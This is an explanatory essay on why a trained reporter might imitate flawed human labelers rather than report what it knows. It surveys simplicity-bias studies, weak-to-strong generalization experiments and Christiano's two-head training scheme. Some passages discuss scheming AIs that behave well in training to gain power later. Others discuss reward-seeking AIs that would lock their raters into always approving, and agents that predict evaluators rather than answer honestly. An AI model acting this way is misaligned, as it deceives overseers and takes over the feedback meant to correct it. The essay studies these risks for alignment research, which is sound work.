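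The evidence that gradient descent follows volume is mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that one earlier study supported the hypothesis, while in another, randomly drawn networks that fit the training data did worse on new examples than networks trained by gradient descent. In the paper's own experiments on three network designs and two datasets, the advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training data grew. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simple model that theorists often use in place of a full network. It proves that random drawing gives worse results as the model gets wider and that gradient descent does better.

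Gradient descent therefore has some biases of its own. The studies measured them by accuracy on new, correctly labeled examples. A translator and a labeler model give the same answers on such examples, so a bias toward networks that do well on them doesn't favor either.

### Small weights and short programs

Developers often add weight decay to training, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that small weights and short programs are closely related for one class of networks. These are looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and can therefore run any program. Their weights must be multiples of a fixed step *δ*. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function. As *K* grows, the smallest possible total size of the weights that compute the function approaches

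Σ |*θ*ᵢ| / *δ* ≈ *K* / log₂ *K*

A similar formula holds for the sum of squares. The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Writing down a network with *n* nonzero weights requires listing their positions, which takes about log₂ *n* bits per weight. Conversely, one can store a program in the pattern of which weights are zero, and the looped network can read the pattern and run the program. By this formula, a program of a million bits needs roughly 50,000 nonzero weights.

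The theorem is too coarse to rank the two reporters. It guarantees only that the ratio of its two sides approaches one, and Christiano's illustrative gap of 9,000 bits in a trillion is far too small to change that ratio noticeably. It also measures weights from zero, while a reporter added to a trained predictor starts from the predictor's weights. The theorem describes the smallest network that computes a function but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it.

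Musat's partial results on whether random weights reproduce a simplicity prior in looped networks were also negative. As the networks grow without limit, independent random weights produce either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never output anything. The favorable result for seven yes-or-no inputs came from networks without loops.

Penalties on weight size can work against the shortest solution. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Even when a network started with weights that solved the task perfectly, training moved it away from them, whether the researchers penalized squared weights, penalized absolute weights or used no penalty. The perfect solutions scored best when the researchers scored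 networks by description length plus fit to the data. Description length and weight size can differ when, for example, a weight is a large round number, since 1,024 takes few bits to write down but adds more than a million to a sum of squares.

### Do a few bits matter in a trillion parameters?

Even if training favors short descriptions, the preference may be too weak to matter here. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this doubt in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on AI systems that would behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Some researchers expect such systems because many different goals would motivate the strategy, so training could produce a system with a very simple one. Carlsmith thought the simpler goal might shorten the description only slightly. His reasoning applies to labeler models because it concerns how much description is needed to point to something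 already in the world model.

He supposed that a model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. Giving each its own code takes 50 bits, so with a reasonably efficient code, pointing to a typical concept takes at most about 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest one. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He also questioned whether complex concepts take more bits to point to at all. "Wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may be harder to learn than "pleasure", but once a system has learned both, it isn't obvious that pursuing one takes more parameters than pursuing the other.

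If the vault's predictor represents both where the diamond is and what a guard would say about it, then by the same estimate the pointers to these two things differ by at most a few dozen bits. The estimate doesn't apply when the world model has no variable for the diamond and the translator therefore needs thousands of bits of rules. Carlsmith presented the calculation as a rough intuition and expected the details to be tricky.

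Whether 50 bits are negligible depends on why training favors simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith found most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other uses, which improves the network's performance. In that case, the saving matters only relative to the network's size, and freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly improve performance. But under the volume hypothesis, each extra bit halves a fit's volume in parameter space however large the network is, so 50 bits give the simpler fit an advantage of about 10^15 to one.

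Carlsmith also argued that training can overcome large odds against desirable goals. Suppose undesirable goals outnumber desirable ones by 2^100 to one, a ratio he made up for illustration. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

Those steps help only if the desired fit performs better in training, where the translator can at best match the labeler model. By Carlsmith's argument, simplicity matters less than performance. For a reporter trained on flawed human labels, selection for performance is also a greater danger than selection for simplicity.

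The order in which a network learns things may matter too. Evolution seems to have had great difficulty producing wheels, perhaps because the intermediate stages are useless. Similarly, once a network has learned a good translator, there might be no small change that leads toward a labeler model, even if the labeler model is shorter. Carlsmith guessed that the order does matter, though he considered the question unsettled. He cited research in which several copies of the language model BERT, trained on the same data, sometimes behaved very differently on new kinds of examples. The contrast-consistent probes also varied between training runs, with some finding Alice's opinion and others the correct topic, though only their random starting weights differed.

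### Digits, colors and watermarks

The most direct test of whether bit counts predict what a network learns comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5, using images with three features that could help. The intended feature was the digit's shape. The digit's color also tended to match the correct answer in the training data. The last column of pixels contained a watermark, drawn from a set of arbitrary patterns, that predicted the label well but only for a network that had memorized the patterns.

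For each feature, the researchers took a model that relies only on that feature and computed the same kind of total that gave the crossover between the translator and the labeler model. The totals predict that a network will use color when it has few examples, because color is easy to learn. With more examples, it should switch to shape, which predicts the labels better. In a separate setup that pitted shape against watermarks, the network should eventually stop using shape, once the watermarks save more bits than it takes to memorize them.

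Nobody can compute the shortest description of a trained network, so the researchers estimated its length from how quickly a network learns. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which all features but one were shuffled, and added up the extra bits needed to encode each new label before learning was complete. For example, if a network needs an average of 0.3 bits more per label over its first 1,000 labels than after it has finished learning, its estimated description length is about 300 bits.

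They then trained new networks on the full images and measured which feature each relied on by shuffling one feature across the test images and recording how much accuracy fell. The number of examples at which networks switched features matched the prediction closely, with a correlation of 0.976 across setups. Adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch away from shape, and making shape a less reliable guide to the label made it happen earlier. But the networks switched gradually, using both features near the crossover, while the ideal learner switches all at once.

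Shape and watermarks compete much as the translator competes with a labeler model that starts out longer but fits the labels better. Shape corresponds to the intended concept, and the watermark to whatever in the input predicts how the labels will depart from it. As Christiano expected, more data eventually moved real networks in this small task from the robust fit to the more predictive one. Networks given less data stayed with the robust fit.

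However, Marty and colleagues started each network from random weights, so their experiment doesn't test whether a pointer into an existing world model is easy to learn. They suggest that earlier training on varied data makes complex solutions easier to learn and reduces the number of examples needed to find them. That could favor the translator if the earlier training built a good representation of the diamond, or the labeler model if it built a good representation of people.

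Their measure of length also depends on the learning procedure. A feature counts as simple if this kind of network learns it quickly, whatever its length in a programming language. The result therefore shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they will use when they have a choice. It gives no independent reason to think that a labeler model with a 1,000-bit description would be quick to learn. To predict what a reporter will do, researchers would need to compare how quickly it learns to translate with how quickly it learns to imitate the labeler, starting from the same predictor.

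### Learning from another model's mistakes

Some researchers already train something much like a reporter on labels from a flawed labeler. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds a layer to a trained image network that predicts human concepts, such as "has a red beak", from the network's activations. Developers rarely have enough labels for every concept, so they often use labels from a second AI model. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines the mistakes in labels from Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects described in words.

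The researchers subtracted the true labels from the model's labels and found that the resulting errors were correlated with specific activations in the image network. When they flipped true labels at random instead, the correlations practically disappeared. The network's activations thus contain information about when the labeler will be wrong, and a layer trained on its labels can learn to use that information. The paper identifies this as one way the layer can end up representing something other than the named concept.

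This meets the condition under which mistakes favor a labeler model, in a system that reads concepts from another network's internal state. But the labeler was a machine, and its errors may be easier to read from an image network's activations than a person's would be. A layer could also learn the errors without modeling how Grounding DINO works, by representing the concept with a few exceptions, like the translator that answers incorrectly only when there is glare on the pedestal.

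Random and systematic errors differ in a similar way in medical imaging. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) reports on networks that learned to outline parts of the heart in ultrasound scans. The researchers added errors to some of the training outlines by leaving them incomplete, distorting their edges or merging neighboring parts. The networks still did fairly well when the errors fell on random parts of the heart, but systematic errors lowered their accuracy more.

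<!-- Note to the editor: the general-versus-narrow solution experiments are left out. The researcher was refused the later paper as "not to be used" and left it to you whether that also covers the forum post (S13). Marks et al. (2025) was refused too and is also left out. -->

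## Do more capable learners copy the labeler more or less?

A more capable learner can represent the vault in finer detail and predict the guard more accurately. Predicting the guard better makes his mistakes easier to learn. Finer detail about the vault could make the translator easier or harder to specify, depending on whether the more detailed world model still contains something that corresponds to the diamond.

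### A world model that outgrows its dictionary

Christiano and colleagues accepted that the translator may be simpler than the labeler model when the predictor is small, so their counterexample makes the predictor larger. The labeler model stays the same length, because its length depends only on how complicated the human is. The translator may grow along with the predictor's world model, and they saw no obvious limit on its length.

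Their example question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the translator needs rules for which bodies are people. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator also needs rules for which molecules make up a body. Atoms require another layer of rules, and physical fields require one more. The table below uses invented lengths of 300 bits for the rules about people and 2,000 bits for each further layer. It also assumes the reporter has to build its human model from scratch.

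| What the predictor represents | Translator | Labeler model | Shorter fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 300 bits | 5,000 bits | Translator |
| Molecules | 2,300 bits | 5,000 bits | Translator |
| Atoms | 4,300 bits | 5,000 bits | Translator |
| Fields | 6,300 bits | 5,000 bits | Labeler model |

Christiano and colleagues said the example wasn't very realistic. The physical world has finite complexity, so nobody could keep adding layers forever, and they didn't expect AI systems to differ from people mainly in their physics. They worried more about messy differences. People can recognize some structures inside a large language model but not many others, and Christiano and colleagues thought models might become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. An AI could also leave out things that people represent. It might predict society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas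 spread, without representing what any individual believes, and a translator would then have to reconstruct the individuals.

The counterexample shows only that the translator can be more complex than a model of the labeler. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so they didn't need to show that large predictors usually have long translators. If a diamond is a natural abstraction, as Wentworth's argument suggests, a large network may still have a simple variable for it among the finer details. But he expected such variables partly because networks can't track every molecule, and this limitation becomes less severe as networks grow.

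Christiano also suggested an upper limit on the computation the translator needs. If the predictor "knows" only what it uses to make its predictions, then extracting that knowledge may take no more computation than the predictor itself, plus an amount that depends on the human's model. A critic replied that some answers take further computation. For example, a predictor may represent where the diamond and the vault's walls are without computing whether the diamond is inside. Even if the limit holds, it rises with the predictor's computation, so it doesn't guarantee that the translator will always need less computation than a labeler model of fixed size.

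One reader of the 2021 report questioned whether the labeler model has a fixed size. In some proposals the report considers, AI assistants teach the labelers as much as possible before labeling begins. A larger budget for the predictor would also produce better assistants, so the reporter would have to imitate a better-informed and more complicated person.

One of the report's authors agreed that this could happen but thought it would affect running time more than description length. There may be a limit to how complicated the best human understanding can become, however much science people do. The assistants would also probably share most of their parameters with the predictor. What they taught the labelers would then already be in the world model, so specifying the better-informed labeler might take few extra bits.

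### A labeler model that overlooks nothing

More capable learners can also learn a stronger rival to the translator. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who watches the footage. The operator supplies the labels, since he knows what he did. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The watcher checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe.

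A reporter that copies the watcher gets this example wrong, while a translator gets it right. A third reporter also gets it right by using the same human concepts as the watcher but reasoning with them much more thoroughly, checking all 100 weaknesses. Perfect reasoning is impossible in practice, since working out the contents of an encrypted message, for instance, could take far too much computation, so this reporter does the best inference it can. If it reasons well enough, it misses the operator's tampering only where the predictor also misses it, and the translator is wrong in those cases too. The operator's labels then don't favor the translator over this third reporter.

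This reporter fails when an attack depends on something that human concepts don't cover. Christiano and colleagues imagine a plan that corrupts a computer's memory through a property of transistors that people don't know about, under conditions that people would consider harmless. The table shows what each reporter does, assuming the predictor detects the tampering.

| How the plan defeats the camera | Copy of the watcher | Best inference in human concepts | Translator |
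|---|---|---|---|
| A trick the watcher thinks of | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
| A trick the watcher would understand but overlooks | Misses it | Reports it | Reports it |
| An effect that human concepts leave out | Misses it | Misses it | Reports it |

As a learner becomes more capable, a reporter of this kind repeats fewer of people's oversights. So if larger models copy fewer of their labelers' mistakes, they might be translating, or they might only be reasoning better within the labeler's concepts. We can distinguish these explanations only with cases like those in the bottom row, which people can't label reliably.

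### What the learner understands first

A capable learner starts out less capable, and what it learns early might affect what it does later. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre pointed out that early in training an AI won't have a detailed model of how people produce the ratings. It will learn piecemeal that some things get good ratings and others get bad ones. He thought "don't hurt the humans" was a much easier idea to form than a model of the rating process, so it should have more influence at this stage. He asked whether some of that simpler motivation would remain after deployment.

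Tyre realized that his hope depended on the AI generalizing far enough but not too far. It must learn something as general as respect for people's bodies from bad ratings for stabbing, shooting and freezing them. Otherwise it might avoid stabbing people with pine-handled knives but still use birch-handled ones. But if it generalizes all the way to the process that produced the ratings, the simple rule no longer offers protection. Every rating then teaches the AI to do whatever that process would rate highly.

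Wentworth still held that reward favors the rating process wherever it differs from what the raters want, and he explained why punishing obvious misconduct wouldn't prevent this. Suppose training includes a simulation in which the AI could lock the raters into suits that always press the thumbs-up button. An AI that wants high ratings and has an accurate model of its training will refuse, because the real raters outside the simulation would mark it down. Training reinforces this reasoning because the behavior was good. After training, the same reasoning leads the AI to lock up the real raters. It can do this without deliberately deceiving anyone or planning beyond the current task.

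Tyre conceded that, in the limit, some ratings would count against the simple rule but none would count against the rating process. He still wasn't fully convinced, and wondered whether an AI that understood its situation would protect the values it already had, though he admitted that the scenario he had arrived at was bizarre.

Wentworth then distinguished built-in urges from explicit planning toward a goal. He thought an AI is general mainly to the extent that it plans, so he expected urges to matter less in AI than in humans. He made an exception for an AI whose abilities jump after training, perhaps because someone finds better prompts for it. Tyre replied that GPT-4 seemed fairly general but closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb.

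Wentworth's argument is about where training eventually leads, while Tyre's is about how much early learning remains when training stops. Both can be right, because training may stop before it reaches that eventual result. The digit experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since networks relied on the easily learned feature when data were limited and moved to the more predictive one as data grew.

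Language models, however, learn to predict human writing before anyone trains them on ratings, which isn't the order Tyre imagined. They therefore already have a detailed model of people when that training starts. They still have to learn the details of the rating process, such as what the raters can see and how long they look at it. A more capable model would probably need fewer ratings to learn these details, leaving less time for the simple rule to become established.

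### Large models that learn from small ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested how capability affects copying by using a small model in place of the human labeler. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task, which it learned imperfectly. They then had the supervisor label new examples and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and called this performance the ceiling.

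They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which has the same form as Mallen and colleagues' measure for probes, with the supervisor's performance as the floor. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered half the gap. A student that copies the supervisor exactly recovers none of it. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

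The models belonged to the GPT-4 family. The largest used about 10 million times as much computation as the smallest in pretraining, the initial training to predict text. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on three kinds of tasks.

| Task | What the student had to predict | Gap recovered | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | The answer to a yes-or-no question | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
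| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some pairs close in size | Falls |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Which of two responses a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Changes little |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, though by very different amounts. The researchers concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

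In chess, training a large model through a series of intermediate models worked better than training it directly on a small model's labels. The small model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labeled puzzles for the next. The largest students benefited most. The method helped only slightly in early tests on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modeling.

### Larger students repeated fewer mistakes

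Burns and colleagues measured copying directly by counting how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor on new examples. A student that always answered correctly would agree with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. After ordinary fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that, so they had learned some of their supervisors' mistakes.

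Larger students, however, agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. The researchers found this surprising, because all the students had trained on the same labels and the larger ones had more capacity to match them. They suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Earlier studies of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, had also found close imitation surprisingly hard.

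On a yes-or-no question, a student that doesn't repeat a wrong answer must give the right one. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can avoid the supervisor's mistake and still make a different one. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less in chess too, but they also recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some large students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same models without fine-tuning. Less copying of the labeler therefore doesn't always mean that a model has learned the intended concept.

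The students also copied more as training went on. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the point of highest accuracy would have recovered more of the gap than training to the end: 15 percentage points more on the language benchmarks and about 5 points more in reward modeling. But finding that point requires correct labels. When the researchers instead chose the stopping point by agreement with the supervisor's labels, they got only about a third of the benefit on the language benchmarks.

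At the end of training, large students repeated fewer of the labeler's mistakes than small ones did, which suggests that more capable learners copy less. But the large students had been more accurate earlier in training, so they may have copied more as it continued. Burns and colleagues expected ordinary training on unlimited data to produce perfect imitation and recover none of the gap. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which enough labels favor the labeler model.

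### Mistakes the student could predict

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's errors with artificial ones to find out how much the kind of error matters. In one experiment, they trained linear probes on a medium-sized model's activations on science questions. The supervisor probes used only some of the activations, while the student probe used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the activations that supervisor didn't use.

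With these labels, the student did hardly better than its supervisors. It agreed with them much more often than they were right, so it had learned their mistakes. When the researchers instead used randomly flipped labels with the same accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, which means it removed the random errors but kept the predictable ones.

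In another experiment, the researchers started with correct labels on the language benchmarks and flipped enough of them to match a real supervisor's error rate. Depending on the version, they flipped labels at random, only on the longest questions, only on the shortest, only where a strong model was very unsure, or only where it was confidently correct. Student performance varied widely between versions, though every set of labels was equally accurate. Students learned the errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. With random flips, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

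These results support the earlier argument that the labeler model gains an advantage only from errors the learner can predict. They are also consistent with a translator with exceptions, because a student that learns to give the wrong answer to long questions needs a rule about length but no model of the supervisor.

### Rewarding confident disagreement

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own answers, including those that contradict the supervisor's labels. The full objective is:

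loss = (1 − *α*) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + *α* × CE(student, student's rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from a target. The rounded answer is 1 or 0, and the researchers set the cutoff so that half the answers in each batch become 1. The weight *α* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students.

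Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.3. At full strength, the confidence loss rounds the student's probability to 1 and combines it with the supervisor's, which makes the target 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still answers "yes".

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few settings they agreed with the correct answers more often than with their training labels. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. Its advantage therefore grew with the difference in capability, unlike the results of ordinary training in chess.

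The loss works when the student already tends toward the right answer. But it doesn't depend on the truth, so if the student has become confident in the labeler's answer, the loss reinforces that instead. If people label only cases they are sure of, the loss also wouldn't help choose between reporters in the vault example, because the translator and the labeler model give the same answers on those cases.

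Other ways of limiting the student helped less. Neither stronger weight decay nor restricting fine-tuning to small adapters brought a significant improvement. The researchers also added random errors to the supervisor's labels, which should help according to the reasoning behind Wentworth's window. The students then reproduced the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but their final accuracy didn't improve.

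Training on flawed labels also made the correct answer easier to recover from the student's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original model's last layer. Once the model had been fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels, the same kind of probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. The probe was also more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. A network can therefore repeat some of the labeler's mistakes even as the correct answer becomes easier to recover from its activations.

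### Which errors the student inherits

Later theory explains how a student can improve on labels it trains only to match. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study learners whose predictions are linear in their training labels. In the simplest case, the student has unlimited data and finds the closest match to the supervisor among the functions it can represent. Let *f* be the correct function and *e* the supervisor's error. The student's average squared error is then

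‖part of *f* the student can't represent‖² + ‖part of *e* the student can represent‖²

The student inherits every supervisor error it can represent and filters out the rest. For example, suppose the supervisor's squared error is 5, of which 1 comes from glare, which the student can represent, and 4 from a pattern it can't. If the student also can't represent part of the truth, and this adds 0.5 to its squared error, its total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

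Suppose a more capable student can represent everything. It no longer misses any of the truth, but it copies all of the supervisor's error, so its total error is 5. A student that gained only the missing part of the truth would have an error of 1. More capability can therefore increase or reduce copying, depending on what it lets the student represent.

The supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how accurate the student becomes. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. They also cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found in experiments that the student's gains depend on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well its abilities complement the student's.

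They also prove that unlabeled data can't always show whether the student has improved. In one example, two worlds produce identical inputs, supervisor predictions and student predictions, but training on the supervisor's labels increases squared error by 1 in one world and reduces it by 3 in the other. You need at least some correct labels to tell the two worlds apart.

A student that can represent all its supervisor's errors may still have too few labels to learn them. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show this in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where the supervisor and student are equally capable. Both use linear regression with *p* weights and train until they fit their data completely, without early stopping or a weight penalty. The supervisor learns from noisy data, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on *m* new inputs.

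If *m* is less than *p*, many settings of the weights fit the student's data, and the student uses the smallest. It generally can't reproduce the supervisor exactly, so it loses some of what the supervisor learned. If it loses more noise than truth, it is more accurate than the supervisor. This may happen for every *m* below *p* or only in one or two ranges, depending on the noise and on how the inputs vary. If *m* is at least *p*, the student generally recovers the supervisor's weights exactly, so it copies the supervisor's mistakes too.

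Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied a student that was more capable than its supervisor because it had more features. When labels were scarcer than features, the student outperformed its supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels. When features were scarcer, the student needed more than a certain number of them to outperform its supervisor, and once it had enough, more labels helped. The scarcer of the two, labels or features, determined how much of the supervisor's error the student filtered out.

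Early stopping is one way to limit copying. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can beat its supervisor by stopping training before it fully absorbs the supervisor's errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025) showed that a stronger penalty on the student's weights can have the same effect when the supervisor's penalty was too weak. Zeinalpour and Najafi also describe experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) on distillation in large language models, where, past a certain point, more teacher-labeled examples reduced the student's advantage toward zero, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

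The theories describe simple models, but they suggest why larger students in OpenAI's experiments could copy fewer errors even though they can represent more of them. Pretraining may make the correct answer much easier for a large model to find, but the supervisor's mistakes only slightly easier to learn. With limited labels, the large student would then learn the task before the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found some support for this in reward modeling. When they first trained students to predict the text of the responses, without showing which ones people preferred, the share of the gap recovered rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

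### A small model in place of a person

A small language model makes mistakes because it lacks some ability, and a larger model's training rarely requires it to predict those mistakes, whereas people's mistakes appear throughout the text it learns from. Burns and colleagues warned that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may imitate human labelers more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated small models. A pointer to the human labeler may therefore be short even where a model of GPT-2-level mistakes is long.

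They tested an extreme version of this by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought. The student could now match every label by copying a word from the question. On average, it recovered 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training and 4.6% with the confidence loss, although the second figure varied widely between tasks. On the original questions, it recovered about 20% and 80%. The supervisor and its mistakes were the same in both versions, so the difference came from how easily the student could find the supervisor's answer.

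The vault case falls somewhere between these versions. Footage of the pedestal doesn't contain the guard's verdict, so a reporter has to work out what he would say. How much the pretrained model helps with this is uncertain for the same reason that the length of the pointer is. Language models also don't automatically reproduce human error. The simulated participants, for example, knew the exact melting point of aluminum.

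The stand-in also makes the correct answers too easy to find. The students' pretraining data may have included many of the benchmark questions, at least indirectly, along with good human answers. Burns and colleagues therefore tested image models that had learned from pictures without labels. They trained linear probes on two of these models, using labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time.

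| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller image model (ResNet-50) | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Stronger image model (ViT-B/8) | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so a student can improve on its supervisor without having been trained on human answers. The stronger student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of its potential accuracy. Two students are too few to establish a trend.

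Another difficulty is that people supplied most of the answers that counted as correct. In reward modeling, the target was the response a person had preferred, so a student that recovered the whole gap would be an excellent model of human labelers. On the language benchmarks, a student could also score very well by answering as a competent person would. These tasks show that a student can avoid a weak model's mistakes, but not that it can avoid the mistakes people share. Chess doesn't have this problem because the best move doesn't depend on what people think, but the share of the gap recovered there fell as students got larger.

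The designers of the vault also planned to label only easy cases, whereas the supervisors labeled both easy and hard questions. Burns and colleagues tested training on easy cases separately, using correct labels. They fine-tuned models on chess puzzles that people find easy and tested them on harder ones. Fine-tuning improved performance on somewhat harder puzzles but not on the hardest, where it sometimes made performance slightly worse. Large models trained on easier language questions often did well on the harder ones too, though accuracy generally improved when training included harder questions.

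## Can the learning rule be changed to favor the concept?

Labels on easy cases can't distinguish the translator from the labeler model, so designers could change how training chooses between fits with the same score. They could add a regularizer, a term in the training objective that penalizes some property of a fit, such as its running time. Or they could change the prior so that it no longer favors the labeler model over the translator.

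A recent theorem gives a reason to look for such changes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models developers who train an agent by rewarding its answers. In its example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and must answer questions about sunshine, which nobody measures. The developers can reward only what they can check, so an agent that predicts how they will evaluate an answer can earn as much reward as an honest one in any weather.

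Friedl and colleagues proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The theorem leaves open how likely an honest agent is. It also doesn't apply to learning rules that depend on how an agent computes its answers, as most proposals for favoring the translator do.

### Two heads that have to agree

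Christiano's 2021 scheme changes the prior so that the translator's rules about language also help specify the people in the world model. The shorter description of those people would then offset the bits used to state the rules.

The learner has one world model and two output heads. The translator head gives the true answer to a question, and the labeler head predicts the person's answer. Learning has two stages:

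1. The learner fixes both heads and part of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions.
2. It fills in the rest of the world model, including the people, on condition that the two heads give the same answers on the training questions.

One can picture the second stage as filling in the people at random and starting over until the heads agree. Most random attempts produce people who use words wrongly, and the condition eliminates them. With fewer possibilities left, it takes fewer bits to single out the right one. If *θ*₁ is what the learner fixes in stage one and *θ*₂ is what it fills in afterwards, the total cost in bits is

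*L*(*θ*₁) + *L*(*θ*₂ | *θ*₁) − log₂(1 / *P*(agree | *θ*₁))

where *P*(agree | *θ*₁) is the probability that a random way of filling in the rest makes the heads agree.

Suppose, for example, that the translator head takes 10 bits to specify and there are 1,024 equally likely models of the guard, only one of which answers the training questions as the translator does. Picking that model normally takes 10 bits. If the heads have to agree on those questions, it is the only model left, so picking it takes no bits. The 10 bits saved offset the 10 bits used to specify the translator head.

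Christiano applied this to his earlier figures, with *N* bits for the world model, 10,000 for the translator head and 1,000 for the labeler head. He assumed that half of the world model belongs to each stage.

| What the learner specifies | Stage one | Stage two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler model only | – | – | *N* + 1,000 |
| Translator only | – | – | *N* + 10,000 |
| Both heads, no condition | *N*/2 + 11,000 | *N*/2 | *N* + 11,000 |
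| Both heads, which must agree | *N*/2 + 11,000 | *N*/2 − 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 |

The last row is the scheme:

(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000

This equals the cost of the labeler model, so the scheme removes the translator's disadvantage without giving it an advantage.

The saving of 10,000 bits assumes that the probability of a randomly chosen world model containing people who use language correctly is 2^−10,000, the same as the probability of drawing the right translator head from a simplicity prior. If random world models contain such people more often, agreement is less surprising and saves fewer bits. At a probability of 2^−6,000, the total would be *N* + 5,000, and the labeler model would still be simpler.

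The saving can't be much larger than 10,000 bits either, because the learner could always make the heads agree by building a copy of the translator's rules into the simulated people, which takes about 10,000 bits. This is why Christiano thought the scheme could at best put the intended concept on equal terms with the model of the labeler.

An ordinary simplicity prior could in principle find the same compression, but the trained model would then have to repeat the search for agreement whenever it answered a question. Christiano's scheme moves that search into training. It still takes a lot of computation, because the learner must estimate, for every candidate first stage, how many ways of completing it would make the heads agree. He was fairly optimistic about this, since the best completion changes slowly as the first stage changes, and training could alternate small steps on each. Generative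 adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, already work similarly.

### Breaking the tie

A commenter asked why the two heads wouldn't become identical. By Christiano's accounting, a second copy of a head adds almost no bits. Two identical labeler heads take 1,000 bits together and always agree, so the condition doesn't reduce the total, which is again *N* + 1,000. Requiring agreement therefore doesn't stop the learner from using the labeler model for both heads.

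To break the tie, Christiano added a second way of producing labels. In the simple labeling process, a person at the scene answers the question. In the complex process, people collect camera footage, answers from many witnesses and records from computers, and work out the answer with help from AI systems. The training data then come in two sets:

- The small set contains only questions that the simple process answers correctly. The two heads must agree on these.
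- The large set adds questions on which the simple process is wrong and the complex process catches the mistake, perhaps a tenth as many as in the small set. The first head must answer all of these correctly.

A head that predicts the simple process now fails on the large set. But a head could also predict the complex process, so each position has three candidates. Christiano assumed that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the complex process 2,000, and translating 10,000. The table shows how many bits each pair adds to the *N* bits for the world model.

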